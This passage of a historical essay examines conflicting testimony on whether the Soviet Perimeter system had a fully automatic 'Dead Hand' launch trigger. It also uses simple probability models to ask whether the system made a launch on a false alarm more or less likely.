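Korobushin spoke first, on 10 December 1992. He told Hines and colleagues that Russia had "a system in place" that would launch every remaining missile even if an attack destroyed all the command centres and killed all the leaders. A combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger it, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

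Korobushin's exact words are uncertain because Ellis Mishulovich, one of the study's authors, wrote the English record from notes of a conversation in Russian. In that record, the system is "in place", but light and pressure "would have" triggered it. The change of tense could mean that Korobushin was describing a plan, but it could also come from the translation, since Russian has a single conditional form for "would trigger" and "would have triggered".

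Four days later Hines asked Danilevich about an automatic system of last resort that others, presumably Korobushin, had described to him. Danilevich's answer, on pages 62 and 63 of the study's second volume, comes from an audio tape, whereas most of the study's interviews survive only as notes or summaries.

Even on tape, Danilevich seems to say two different things. He first recalled that the Soviet side had built a system in which, once seismic activity showed that a massive attack had occurred, a missile would go up and signal "the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". He thought the Americans had built the same thing earlier. When Hines pointed out that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket, Danilevich said, "Yes, that's right," and added that the signal then went out automatically.

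When Hines came back to the Dead Hand by name, Danilevich said both countries had had such ideas. "But this is a dangerous business because automation is automation." It could cause an accidental nuclear war, he said, so "this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice". (The tape is unclear at one point in this answer, and the transcriber guessed at the words "not being realized".)

In 1993, Kataev described the Dead Hand as one of two triggers for the command missiles. He said the central command would first unblock it, and the sensors at each command missile could then launch the rocket without another order. Burr and Savranskaya, who summarise the interviews, list the signals for the automatic trigger as light, seismic shock, radiation and "atmospheric density".

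Surikov is the only one of the four who claimed to have worked on the trigger himself. From 1976 to 1992 he was deputy director of the missile industry's main research institute. On 11 September 1993 he told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed a system with seismic, light and radiation sensors. It would launch the command missiles if the leaders were dead or unable to communicate. He presented the design to his director, Yuri Mozzhorin, and to Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary responsible for military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, then turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

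If Surikov was right, the general who told Hines that the automatic system was in place had earlier helped to stop it.

Valery Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several automatic designs before 1985, which agrees with Surikov's account of the outcome. Hoffman's account, in which the leaders had second thoughts, agrees too, but he relied on Yarynich.

| Witness | Date | How he could have known | What he said about the automatic trigger |
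|---|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | 10 December 1992 | Responsible for the rocket forces' control systems | In place, but off outside a crisis |
| Danilevich | 14 December 1992 | Wrote doctrine for the General Staff | The Soviet side had the idea and rejected it |
| Kataev | 1993 | Advised the Central Committee's head of defence industry | One of two triggers, which the central command had to unblock |
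| Surikov | 11 September 1993 | Said he led the design team | Industry approved it, Akhromeyev refused it |
| Yarynich | March 2009 | Worked on Perimeter from 1984 | The high command rejected several designs before 1985 |

### Checking Surikov's story

Surikov gives the most detailed account of the refusal, but nobody else has confirmed it. Akhromeyev died in August 1991, more than a year before Korobushin told Hines about the system. Hines interviewed Mozzhorin in April 1993, five months before Surikov named him, and Burr and Savranskaya do not list Mozzhorin among the witnesses who discussed the trigger.

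Some indirect evidence supports this. Korobushin ran the General Staff's research centre for operations and strategy, so he was a natural person for Akhromeyev to consult about a new command system. He also evidently had access to the marshal. In his own interview he mentioned advising Akhromeyev on two other occasions, once to hold exercises with limited nuclear strikes and once to withdraw from East Germany. Akhromeyev rejected both proposals.

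Surikov also had little reason to invent the design's rejection, since an engineer who wanted to impress an American visitor would more likely have said that his machine was in service. He might still have exaggerated his own part in the design, or how close it came to approval.

Akhromeyev's refusal is harder to date. A note by Hines in the record puts it after 6 September 1984, when Akhromeyev became chief of the General Staff. But it could have come earlier, because Gelii Batenin, a general who worked for Akhromeyev, told Hines and colleagues that the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had treated Akhromeyev as the real chief since 1982. Batenin said this was because Ustinov and the official chief barely spoke to each other.

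If Surikov gave Baklanov's title correctly, the refusal came in 1988, about three years after Perimeter went on duty, because Baklanov became a Central Committee secretary only that year and Akhromeyev left the General Staff at the end of it. More likely, Surikov or Hines used Baklanov's later title. From 1983 Baklanov was minister of general machine building, and his ministry oversaw Surikov's institute, so an engineer there could well have had to brief him about the design in the early or middle 1980s.

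### A complaint from 1985

One piece of evidence is a document from the time rather than a recollection. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), Podvig published a 1985 Central Committee paper on how to make the strategic forces more effective, written by Oleg Belyakov, the head of the committee's defence industry department. Belyakov complained that officials had not paid enough attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis. He considered the idea extremely important and added in brackets that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary.

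Belyakov's paper shows that the fully automatic system was still a proposal in 1985, the year Perimeter went on combat duty. The proposal matches Korobushin's description of a system that leaders would switch on in a crisis and that would need nobody afterwards. Korobushin may have been describing the proposal, or may have conflated it with the system in service.

The paper is especially hard to reconcile with the account of Kataev, an adviser in Belyakov's department. Kataev dated the working system to the early 1980s, yet in 1985 Belyakov was complaining that officials had neglected the automatic version. Perhaps Kataev was dating the command missiles, and his colleagues still wanted to add the automatic trigger.

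Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never built the automatic system, which he calls the Dead Hand, and that people often mistake Perimeter for it. Perimeter only carries a launch order, he says, while the Dead Hand would have produced one. When a reader objected that Perimeter had an automatic response, Podvig answered that it "did not and does not".

The paper alone does not prove that much, because a proposal that officials were neglecting in 1985 could still have succeeded by 1990. Podvig's confidence must rest partly on other research. A blog post replying to Thompson's article, *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), makes the same distinction, but it takes its facts from Podvig, so it is not further evidence.

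### One set of rockets with two triggers

The witnesses contradict each other less if "Dead Hand" meant different things to different people. The Independent reported in 1993 that, according to Blair, Russian commanders used the name for the bunker south of Moscow and the system around it. Blair said that system included a small human team. Hines also used the name broadly. A chronology in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), lists the "Dead Hand missile component" as a separate item, which he thought had probably been operational.

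Kataev's description suggests that designers had two ways to launch a single set of command missiles, one triggered by officers and the other by sensors. On this reading, the Soviet Union built the missiles and the manual trigger, but the General Staff refused the automatic one.

This makes sense of Danilevich's two answers. He said a system with missiles was built, which was Perimeter, and it broadcasts automatically after launch. He said the idea of a launch with nobody to order it was rejected. This reading also fits Surikov's account, since he denied that the trigger mechanism had been built but not that the command missiles existed.

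The sensors would have added to the confusion, because both designs need equipment that detects explosions. In Perimeter, a positive reading helps to give the officers authority to launch, while in the Dead Hand it would have fired the rockets. Someone who knew that the sensors existed, but not what a positive reading led to, could honestly have described either system.

Korobushin's interview is harder to reconcile with this account. He was answering a question about Presidential Directive 59 and arguing that killing the leaders would achieve nothing, so "anyone" could have meant anyone in Moscow. But when the interviewer asked about earthquakes, he said the safeguard was the off switch and did not mention a crew. When Thompson asked Yarynich nearly the same question in 2009, Yarynich immediately pointed to the people in the bunker. If Korobushin knew that officers made the last decision,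 he missed an obvious chance to say so, unless the note-taker left it out.

### A system that changed over time

The witnesses might also have described one system at different stages. On paper, this almost certainly happened, since Yarynich spoke of several designs.

It is much less likely that an automatic trigger entered service and officers later replaced it. Belyakov's complaint implies that the system had no automatic trigger in 1985, and Blair's reconstruction of the 1984 exercise already includes a human team. Korobushin said in December 1992 that the system was in place "right now", so he was not remembering an early version.

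The change could explain Korobushin's words only if the General Staff installed the automatic trigger after 1985, despite having rejected it. Danilevich left the General Staff at the end of 1989, so he might not have known about a decision in 1990 or 1991. But that would have been an odd time to make one, because the Cold War was ending and the army was short of money. By 2009 Yarynich was again describing a system with people in it, so the General Staff would also have had to reverse the decision without anyone mentioning it.

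A milder version of this idea is that engineers installed automatic triggers but left them blocked. That would fit Korobushin's statement that the system was in place but not on, and Kataev's that the central command had to unblock it. Danilevich might have counted a blocked trigger as an idea that nobody had put into practice. But if Surikov was right that the mechanism "was never realized", there were no triggers to block.

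### Mistakes and boasts

Korobushin had a motive to exaggerate. He brought up the Dead Hand while comparing Soviet command systems favourably with American ones, and a crew that might refuse to launch would have weakened his boast. His mistake about rockets in orbit also suggests he was careless with technical details.

His answer to another question is a further reason for caution. He told the interviewers that the Soviet side had never planned limited nuclear strikes or even studied them in theory. When Hines told Danilevich about similar denials, the general smiled and said that the General Staff had designed several such options. One would have sent six missiles to Europe and two to the United States. Danilevich explained that the staff did not normally involve the rocket forces in such planning.

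One of the two generals was therefore wrong about a large part of Soviet war planning. The mistake may have been honest, since each knew only his own side of a secretive organisation. This weakens Danilevich's testimony as well. He wrote doctrine, while Korobushin was responsible for the control equipment, so Korobushin should have been the better witness on what was connected to what.

Danilevich and Surikov may have had reasons to deny the automatic trigger. A retired officer speaking to former enemies might have wanted his service to look responsible. Kataev and Surikov worked together by then, and Hines thanked both for helping to arrange his interviews. Yet the two men disagreed about whether the trigger existed, which suggests at least that they had not coordinated their accounts.

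The explanation with two triggers fits the evidence best, provided that Korobushin exaggerated or the notes of his interview left something out. Surikov's admission that his design failed, Danilevich's taped answer and Belyakov's paper all support it. It does not explain why Kataev described the automatic trigger in such detail as a working part of the system.

Some Western specialists have reached the opposite conclusion. Burr and Savranskaya name Steven Zaloga's 2002 history of Soviet nuclear forces and a 2003 newspaper article in which Blair wrote that the command rockets could launch virtually the entire missile force "without human intervention". Podvig thinks Blair treated two questions as one. Missiles could leave their silos without their local crews, but we can infer little from this about who or what had fired the command rockets.

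### Reasons that the witnesses gave

Surikov's interview contains no reason for Akhromeyev's refusal, and Korobushin did not mention the refusal. Danilevich is the only witness who gave reasons for rejecting the automatic trigger, and he did not claim to have been present for the decision.

| Possible reason | Who stated it | What he was talking about |
|---|---|---|
| It could start a war by accident | Danilevich | The automatic trigger |
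| Better warning and faster missiles left time for people to decide | Danilevich | The automatic trigger, as things stood in 1992 |
| Protected weapons and spare command centres did the same job | Danilevich | What the Soviet side did instead |
| The equipment was unreliable | Surikov | Whether Soviet forces could survive an attack and respond |
| Leaders did not want control to leave the command | Nobody | Later inference |

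Danilevich's fear of an accident was well founded. He said in an earlier interview that the warning systems had on "numerous occasions" given signals that could have been interpreted as a nuclear attack. Those signals went to people, who were able to doubt them.

Kataev's version of the trigger would have been especially risky, because each command missile had its own sensors and any one missile could broadcast the order to the whole force. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five command missiles, and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of launching by mistake during a crisis. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false launch is

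1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or about 1 in 20. Adding more command missiles makes it harder for an attacker to destroy them all, but it also makes a mistake more likely. A crew in one central bunker avoids this problem, because a faulty sensor beside one rocket cannot fire it.

Korobushin's off switch would have prevented such accidents in peacetime but not during a crisis, when the system was on and false signals were most dangerous. When Hines asked Danilevich whether a switch would make the automatic system acceptable, Danilevich didn't raise this problem and changed the subject to other ways of guaranteeing retaliation. He may have thought the automatic trigger was unnecessary as well as dangerous.

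He argued in part that warning systems had improved and missiles could now launch within seconds, so there was time to gather "a whole quorum of decision makers". A faster launch does leave more time to deliberate. If leaders have 14 minutes, cutting the missiles' preparation time from two minutes to a few seconds gives them nearly all 14 instead of at most 12.

But Danilevich said "today" in December 1992, after the United States had destroyed its Pershing II missiles under the 1987 treaty. In 1984 or 1985 the missiles were still in West Germany, and their short flight left no time to gather a quorum. The argument is also too broad, because if better warning had removed the need for a last resort, the Soviet Union would not have needed Perimeter either, yet it put Perimeter on duty in 1985.

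His argument about protected forces is stronger. He said that the Soviet Union had created a reserve of mobile missiles and submarines that an enemy could hardly destroy, and that a tenth of the arsenal could cause unacceptable damage. He said a launch order could come from the command centres of the General Staff, the rocket forces, strategic aviation, the navy or the army, and he listed the command missiles last.

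An automatic trigger adds little to a system with so many other ways to send the order. Suppose that each of the five command centres has a 30 per cent chance of surviving an attack and sending the order, independently of the others. All five would fail in 0.7⁵, or about 17 attacks out of 100. If a manned bunker then succeeds three times out of four, no order goes out in about 4 attacks out of 100. If an automatic trigger succeeds nine times out of ten, that falls to just under 2. Removing the crew would prevent about 2.5 failures per 100 attacks.

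The benefit would be larger if one strike could destroy all five centres together. Retaliation would then depend on the bunker alone, and the failures would fall from 25 in 100 with a crew to 10 in 100 without one. The more a planner feared such a decapitation strike, the more attractive the Dead Hand's automatic trigger would look.

### Reasons that later writers inferred

Distrust of the equipment is often given as one reason the fully automatic design was turned down, but the evidence for this is indirect. Burr and Savranskaya quote Danilevich as saying that the Soviet side found automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable". In the taped answer they cite, he called the system dangerous but did not use the word "unreliable". He may have been referring to unreliability when he said that "automation is automation".

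Surikov discussed reliability in the same interview as the Dead Hand, but as a separate subject. He said that knowledgeable leaders doubted that Soviet communications, launch equipment and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. He used these doubts to explain why the Soviet Union preferred to strike first, a claim that Danilevich disputed for the 1980s.

Doubt that any order would get through could have led a leader to favor the automatic trigger, because it needed fewer surviving people and links, or to reject it, if he expected its sensors and transmitters to fail along with everything else. Surikov did not attribute to anyone the separate fear of a mistaken launch.

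Commanders may also have wanted to keep control, though no witness gave this as a reason for the refusal. Danilevich recalled that designers worked first on preventing unauthorised launches, and only afterwards on ensuring that authorised ones would happen. He also said that Soviet officials' public threat to answer even one American nuclear weapon with their whole arsenal was propaganda. In a real attack, he said, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do".

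The General Staff therefore wanted the Americans to expect an automatic response while its own leaders remained free to choose. The Dead Hand would have turned the bluff into a real commitment. Danilevich also distrusted fixed plans because, he said, planners could write a thousand scenarios and the war would follow the 1,001st.

These remarks concern leaders who were still alive, however, and Perimeter matters only when they are dead or cut off. By giving the preliminary command, they had already agreed to let control pass to a few officers outside their own circle, which is a form of predelegation. But the record suggests that they did not accept a launch that no person had ordered.

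Rivalry between the armed forces and the arms industry may also have played a part. In Surikov's account, the supporters of the automatic trigger came from industry or were party officials who oversaw it, such as Belyakov, while the two men who opposed it were generals. Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, told Hines that the defence ministry had also opposed mobile long-range missiles, but the industrialists had overruled it.

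The generals won the argument over the Dead Hand, which was unusual. The timing may have helped them, though none of the witnesses makes this connection. Ustinov had spent most of his career running the arms industry, and Danilevich said that Ustinov usually sided with it. Ustinov died in December 1984, and Sergei Sokolov, a professional soldier, succeeded him as defence minister. If Akhromeyev refused the trigger in 1985 or later, industry had already lost its strongest ally.

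Secrecy gave the General Staff another possible reason to refuse. An automatic response can deter an enemy only if he knows about it, which is why Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary. But Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led the Soviet arms negotiators at the time, told Thompson that the military had kept Perimeter secret even from them. A secret Dead Hand would have deterred nobody while still carrying the full risk of an accident, so a military unwilling to reveal it had little reason to build it. Nobody is on record as arguing this at the time, however.

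### The automation that leaders accepted

Soviet leaders automated much of Perimeter and let it bypass most of the chain of command, so it may seem strange to credit them with caution about automation. Perimeter differs from the rejected design in only one step, the officers' launch decision.

| Step | Perimeter | Fully automatic design |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the system on | Leaders | Leaders |
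| Detect explosions and test the links | Machines | Machines |
| Decide to launch | Duty officers | Machines |
| Broadcast the order | Command missiles | Command missiles |
| Launch the silo missiles | Machines | Machines |

The objection is partly right, because the leaders gave up thousands of chances to catch a false order when they let the command missiles bypass the local crews. Their rejection of the fully automatic Dead Hand is therefore poor evidence that they valued human judgement throughout the system. They may have wanted only one reliable check near the top and obedience from everyone below it.

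Even so, the officers' decision is different in kind from the automated steps. The machines before it supply the signals and allow the officers to order a launch, and the machines after it carry out their order. A mistake by the earlier machines need not launch anything when officers make the decision, but in the fully automatic design the same mistake would start a nuclear war.

Keeping people in that step would also delay retaliation only slightly, even if a crew took five minutes to decide. Perimeter works to a slower timetable than a launch made before the enemy's warheads arrive, which Danilevich said was "completely impossible" with manual control because the system had to deliver data on the attack in seconds.

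The bunker also had to keep the crew alive, and Danilevich feared there might be nobody willing to press the button. An automatic trigger would have removed that risk, but if he and Surikov were right, the General Staff chose to accept it.

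## Whether the system made a launch on a false alarm less likely

The officers in the bunker could prevent a mistaken launch only after the leaders had died or lost contact. Valery Yarynich thought that Perimeter also made a mistaken launch less likely while the leaders were alive. A leader who expects to be dead in ten minutes, and who doubts that anyone will retaliate after him, has a reason to launch on the first report of an attack. If he is sure that someone will retaliate, he can wait to find out whether the report is true.

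Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, also told Thompson that the Soviet Union built Perimeter to restrain itself. He said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

In Thompson's account, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact once the Pershing missiles were in Germany. If the radar showed something ominous but unclear, the leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait. If the cause was a flock of geese, no explosion would follow and the system would stand down. Yarynich said the Soviets had the system because it is much easier to confirm a nuclear explosion at home than a launch thousands of kilometres away.

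*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* partly supports him. In the original design it describes, the leader would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack but could cancel if the signal proved false. But the book takes its account of the command system mainly from Blair and draws partly on Yarynich, so its support may not be fully independent. The government also ordered the command missile in 1974, nine years before the Pershings arrived, and Yarynich joined the project only in 1984, so self-restraint may be a benefit that people noticed later rather than the reason for building the system.

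### When it pays to wait

A small calculation makes the argument more precise. A leader who has received a warning must either launch now or wait, and he assumes that he will die if he waits and the attack is real. Let p be the chance that the attack is real, V the value he places on retaliating, C the harm from a mistaken launch, and s the chance that retaliation happens without him.

Launching at once is worth pV − (1 − p)C. Waiting is worth psV, since a false alarm then costs nothing and a real attack still brings retaliation with probability s. He prefers to launch only if

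p > C / (C + V(1 − s))

The table gives this threshold for three kinds of leader. All the values are invented.

| Leader | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values revenge ten times as much as avoiding a mistake (C = V/10) | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Values them equally (C = V) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Values avoiding a mistake ten times as much (C = 10V) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With C = V, a leader who has little faith in his successors launches once he is 53 per cent sure of the attack. If he trusts them, he waits until he is 91 per cent sure. The system changes the behaviour of a vengeful leader most, since a cautious one would have waited anyway in nearly every case.

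The formula gives late retaliation the same value as an immediate launch. Perimeter can preserve the launch order, but a leader who waits loses most of his land-based missiles. If he values a strike with the remaining missiles at half of a full strike, then with C = V and s = 0.9 the threshold falls from 0.91 to about 0.65. If he values it at 15 per cent, the threshold is 0.54, and the system has little effect on his decision.

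According to a Soviet document cited by Podvig, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who regarded that as sufficient revenge would have lost little by waiting to see whether a warning was real. President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, announced in March 1983, threatened to weaken the case for waiting, because a shield that could not stop a full Soviet strike might have stopped a smaller one by the surviving launchers.

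Perimeter's effect also depends on what s would have been without it. The Soviet Union had other reserve command posts and channels, so Perimeter accounts only for the increase in s. And s has to be the leader's own estimate, made within minutes. If Danilevich was right that the political leadership stayed away from nuclear exercises after 1972, it is far from obvious that a General Secretary would have trusted a secret system of buried antennas and radio rockets enough to rely on it for the country's retaliation.

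The duty officers' freedom to refuse protects against a launch if the system hands them authority by mistake. But it also makes retaliation less likely, which gives the leader a reason to launch before the decision falls to them. A fully automatic trigger would have given him more assurance that retaliation would follow.

### Whether Moscow would have launched on warning

Yarynich's argument assumes that Soviet leaders might otherwise have launched before anything exploded. The witnesses disagree about that.

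| Witness or writer | What would have set off a Soviet launch |
|---|---|
| Khromov | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |
| Podvig, in his later work | The same |
| Korobushin | By implication, confirmed warning: his timeline ends before the first impact |
| Danilevich | Data from the early-warning system, as one option |
| Surikov | The leaders' own decision to strike first |
| Blair | Warning, with forces close to a hair trigger |

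Gennady Khromov stated categorically in a handwritten note that leaders could use the minutes between detection and impact to decide and prepare, but could issue the launch order only after the first explosions. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, which Podvig edited in 2001, calls launch on warning the main option in Soviet doctrine. Khromov's notes strongly influenced Podvig, persuading him that the book had borrowed American categories that did not fit.

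Podvig gives other reasons too. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers were arguing over strategy, and a high-level commission set up to settle the dispute considered and rejected launch on warning. Soviet radars stood on the edge of the country and detected missiles late, while the United States had radars far forward of its own territory. Satellites could provide a second source of warning, but he thinks they added little to the time for a decision. American missiles of the 1970s were also too inaccurate to destroy most Soviet silos, so the Soviet Union was under less pressure to launch its missiles before losing them.

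Some physical evidence also supports Khromov's version. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union hardened its newest heavy missile, the R-36M2, so that it could fly through a nuclear mushroom cloud. Khromov said the hardening programme cost as much as the hardened silos of the early 1970s. A country that counted on launching before the first explosion would have had much less use for such a missile, although a careful planner might have paid to be able to launch either before or after it.

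Korobushin's timeline contradicts this less directly than it seems to. He described what the system could do in 14 minutes, and a force may be able to launch on warning without intending to. Podvig himself accepts that the Soviet system made launching on warning technically possible.

Surikov's account is harder to reconcile with Khromov's. Surikov thought doubts about the equipment had led Moscow to prefer striking first, and he told Hines and colleagues that launching under attack was a much less attractive fallback. He also insisted that the Americans planned to strike first in a crisis, and told Hines that anyone who denied it was ignorant or lying. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the study's analysts concluded that Americans had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far fear of nuclear war restrained Moscow.

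Still, Surikov's reasoning is consistent with Yarynich's. If leaders lean towards striking first when they expect retaliation to fail, a system that makes retaliation more certain should make them less inclined to do so. Surikov's account may be good evidence of the motive even if he is wrong about the posture.

If Khromov's version is correct, however, Perimeter could have done little to prevent a launch on a false alarm. Nobody in Moscow would have launched before an explosion, so no radar error could have started a war by itself, with or without command missiles. Perimeter would still have made the rule of waiting easier for leaders to accept. They could promise to wait for the first explosion only if they thought somebody would be able to act after it, and in a real emergency they might have broken a rule that seemed to guarantee defeat.

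Russia's present rule is less clear. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig reads this as allowing launch on warning. He also thinks Moscow may have included it to keep an attacker uncertain. He sees no change in the geography that made waiting the better choice.

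### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the early-warning satellites. According to Chatham House, a research institute in London, he became suspicious because the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and he did not think the system could be that reliable in the conditions that night.

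Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. Nobody could see a missile in the satellite's picture, and no radar had confirmed one. Five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike. The satellites had entered service only the previous December, and he had spent weeks removing faults from the main computer. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He reported a false alarm, and investigators found that the software had misinterpreted sunlight.

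Chatham House thinks the false alarm Petrov handled could very easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig considers that extremely unlikely, though he gives Petrov full credit for making the right call under pressure. Three command posts ranked above Petrov's, and the alarm had probably gone up to them automatically, as alarms fairly regularly did. If everyone had believed it, the leaders could have issued the preliminary command, but the forces would then have waited for explosions, and there would have been none.

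Podvig's last point depends on Khromov's rule. If Korobushin's timeline instead describes what leaders would have done, Petrov's report mattered much more. Several layers of command also don't guarantee that a mistake will be caught. On 1 September, Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board after mistaking it for an American reconnaissance plane. The pilot reported flashing lights, but nobody on the ground took them as a sign that it might be a civilian plane. The mistake involved one aircraft rather than a decision to start a nuclear war, but it happened in the same month as Petrov's report and under the same strain.

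More important for Yarynich's claim, Perimeter did not go on duty until January 1985, so it cannot have steadied anyone in September 1983. People stayed calm that night because they distrusted new equipment and expected a real attack to be huge and to come out of a crisis. In the formula, these reasons lower p rather than raise s. A leader who shared Petrov's estimate of 50-50 and set C equal to V would have waited even if he had almost no faith in his successors. The vengeful leader in the table's first row would have launched if s were 0.1 and been exactly undecided if it were 0.9.

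### The Norwegian rocket

On the morning of 25 January 1995, when Perimeter had been on duty for ten years, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of the Russian radar at Olenegorsk on the Kola peninsula, and was much bigger than anything that had flown from the site before. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The Interfax news agency reported that Russian defences had shot the rocket down, although there were none in the region, and withdrew the story about an hour later.

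Podvig doubts that Boris Yeltsin used his briefcase that day. Even if Yeltsin did, he could have done no more than issue the preliminary command. Podvig therefore considers this alarm, like Petrov's, less dangerous than its reputation suggests.

By Yarynich's account, Perimeter was meant for this kind of signal, a single unexplained object on one radar. He described leaders switching the system on and waiting. There is no evidence that Yeltsin or his generals did so. They may have seen no need, since relations with the West were good. The best-known alarm of Perimeter's years in service therefore doesn't show that the system calmed anyone.

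### What could make a mistake more likely

Yarynich's remedy for an unclear signal is to switch Perimeter on by giving the preliminary command. A leader who has been told that this is the safe choice may choose it often. Giving the command on every doubtful radar track would repeatedly expose the country to whatever can go wrong afterwards.

Writing about the upgraded bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, Podvig questions whether it matters much that an officer turns a key on seeing a red light, rather than the signal going straight to the circuit. He worries more about automation at the earlier stage, when machines assess the warning data and people decide on the preliminary command. If those people react mechanically to the machines' output, their presence adds little.

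Switching the system off again may not be simple. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, one reason for not deploying the automatic version was that it might be impossible to stop the sequence once it had begun. The version in service needs a human order to launch the command rockets, which removes the worst of that risk. But leaders who activated the system because of a false alarm, such as one caused by geese, might still be unable to reach every post to cancel the activation.

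Perimeter also adds a way for war to start by accident, because it could wrongly hand the launch decision to the crew in the bunker. In the earlier illustration, which used made-up sensor error rates, this happened in about 1 crisis in 900. If the crew then launched nine times out of ten, there would be roughly 100 mistaken launches in 100,000 crises. Suppose Perimeter also cuts the leaders' own mistaken launches to a tenth.

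| Leaders' mistaken launches without Perimeter, per 100,000 crises | Leaders' mistaken launches with Perimeter | Launches from the bunker | Total with Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 50 | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under these assumptions, the system makes the country safer only if its leaders would otherwise have launched on a false alarm in more than about 1 crisis in 900. Whether Yarynich was right therefore depends largely on who is right about launch on warning. If Surikov and Blair describe Soviet leaders correctly, Perimeter may well have prevented more accidents than it could cause. If Khromov's description is correct, Perimeter had little to prevent, and the bunker was an added risk. The real frequencies are unknown, and a different guess about accidental explosions would greatly change the 1-in-900 threshold.

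Bruce Blair worried more about crises than about the average risk. He believed that by 1983 the whole Soviet system, not only the Kremlin, was primed to expect an attack and answer it very quickly, which made it prone to error. In a crisis, leaders are more inclined to believe a warning, communications are more likely to fail, and Perimeter is more likely to be on. Yarynich's argument also applies mainly to crises, because hardly anyone would believe a warning in quiet times. Leaders would therefore get Perimeter's reassurance at the same times that it added danger. Blair's own remedy was to make missiles slower to launch, so that a false alarm could not lead to their launch. He told Thompson that there was no reason to keep thousands of them on something close to a hair trigger.

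### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

A system cannot deter an enemy who does not know it exists. Stanley Kubrick joked about this in *Dr. Strangelove*, where the Soviet ambassador explains that his government had planned to announce its doomsday machine at the party congress the following Monday. The Soviet Union held several party congresses without announcing Perimeter. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about the system, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that."

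Thompson gives two reasons for keeping Perimeter secret, besides the military's general love of secrecy. Officers feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew about it. And if Perimeter was meant to calm Soviet leaders, it could work without the Americans knowing about it, because s in the formula is the Soviet leader's own belief.

The second explanation shows why Soviet leaders could tolerate secrecy, but not why they preferred it. They would have been just as sure of revenge if Washington had known about the system, and they would also have gained a deterrent. Habit and fear of sabotage are better reasons. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union never tried to explain any of its command principles to the United States, including its preference for waiting. He doubts that an explanation would have helped, since the Soviet promise in 1982 not to be the first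 to use nuclear weapons was met mostly with disbelief.

Secrecy carried risks for both countries. An American planner who had never heard of Perimeter might have thought that killing a few dozen people in Moscow would prevent retaliation, the belief that makes a decapitation strike tempting. He might also have assumed that Soviet leaders would launch on the first warning, and hurried his own decisions. By 2009 Yarynich wanted Russia to talk openly about the system so that it could deter future enemies too. "It's nonsense not to talk about Perimeter," he said. That February, Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official of the rocket forces, had shown Thompson out almost as soon as Thompson mentioned the system.

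### Dead Hand as a public threat

In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, was trading insults with Donald Trump over an American ultimatum on the war in Ukraine. On 31 July, he advised Trump on social media to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is also known, could be. The next day, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "the appropriate regions" in response.

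Trump did not say whether he meant nuclear-armed submarines or only nuclear-powered ones. Nuclear-armed submarines patrol within range of Russia anyway, so the order may have changed nothing at sea. As an attempt at deterrence, the exchange still went badly for Medvedev, because submarines close to Russia shorten the warning time, and fear of a strike with little warning was the original argument for Perimeter. The exchange was also a poor test of Yarynich's proposal that governments should understand the system before a crisis. Medvedev used its nickname as a taunt during a quarrel and did not explain that the system retaliates rather than striking first.

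The threats continued in other forms. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* reports that after Trump cancelled a planned summit in Budapest, Putin announced in late October that Russia had successfully tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. It treats the announcement as a sign of desperation.

When Western newspapers wrote about the Kosvinsky bunker in September 2026, Russian state media repeated the story. Yesina (2026), in *Russia has modernised the "Perimeter" retaliatory nuclear strike system*, described Perimeter in the government newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta as a deterrent that guaranteed a retaliatory strike. She quoted the American specialist Jeffrey Lewis, who thought the work showed Russian concern about growing American capabilities. Belkin (2026), in *Expert Kazakov*, quoted a member of a Moscow foreign policy council who said that the system worked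 around the clock and had never been off. Podvig disagrees with those who see the upgrade as paranoid, arguing that any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack.

A threat like this can deter an enemy even if it is vague. If he believes that some launch order will get through, he has reason enough not to attack Moscow's leaders, whatever he thinks about the crew. But public talk of an automatic system could also persuade him that Russia might launch by mistake, and in a crisis that belief could make him more nervous rather than more careful.

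### Russian early warning in 2025 and 2026

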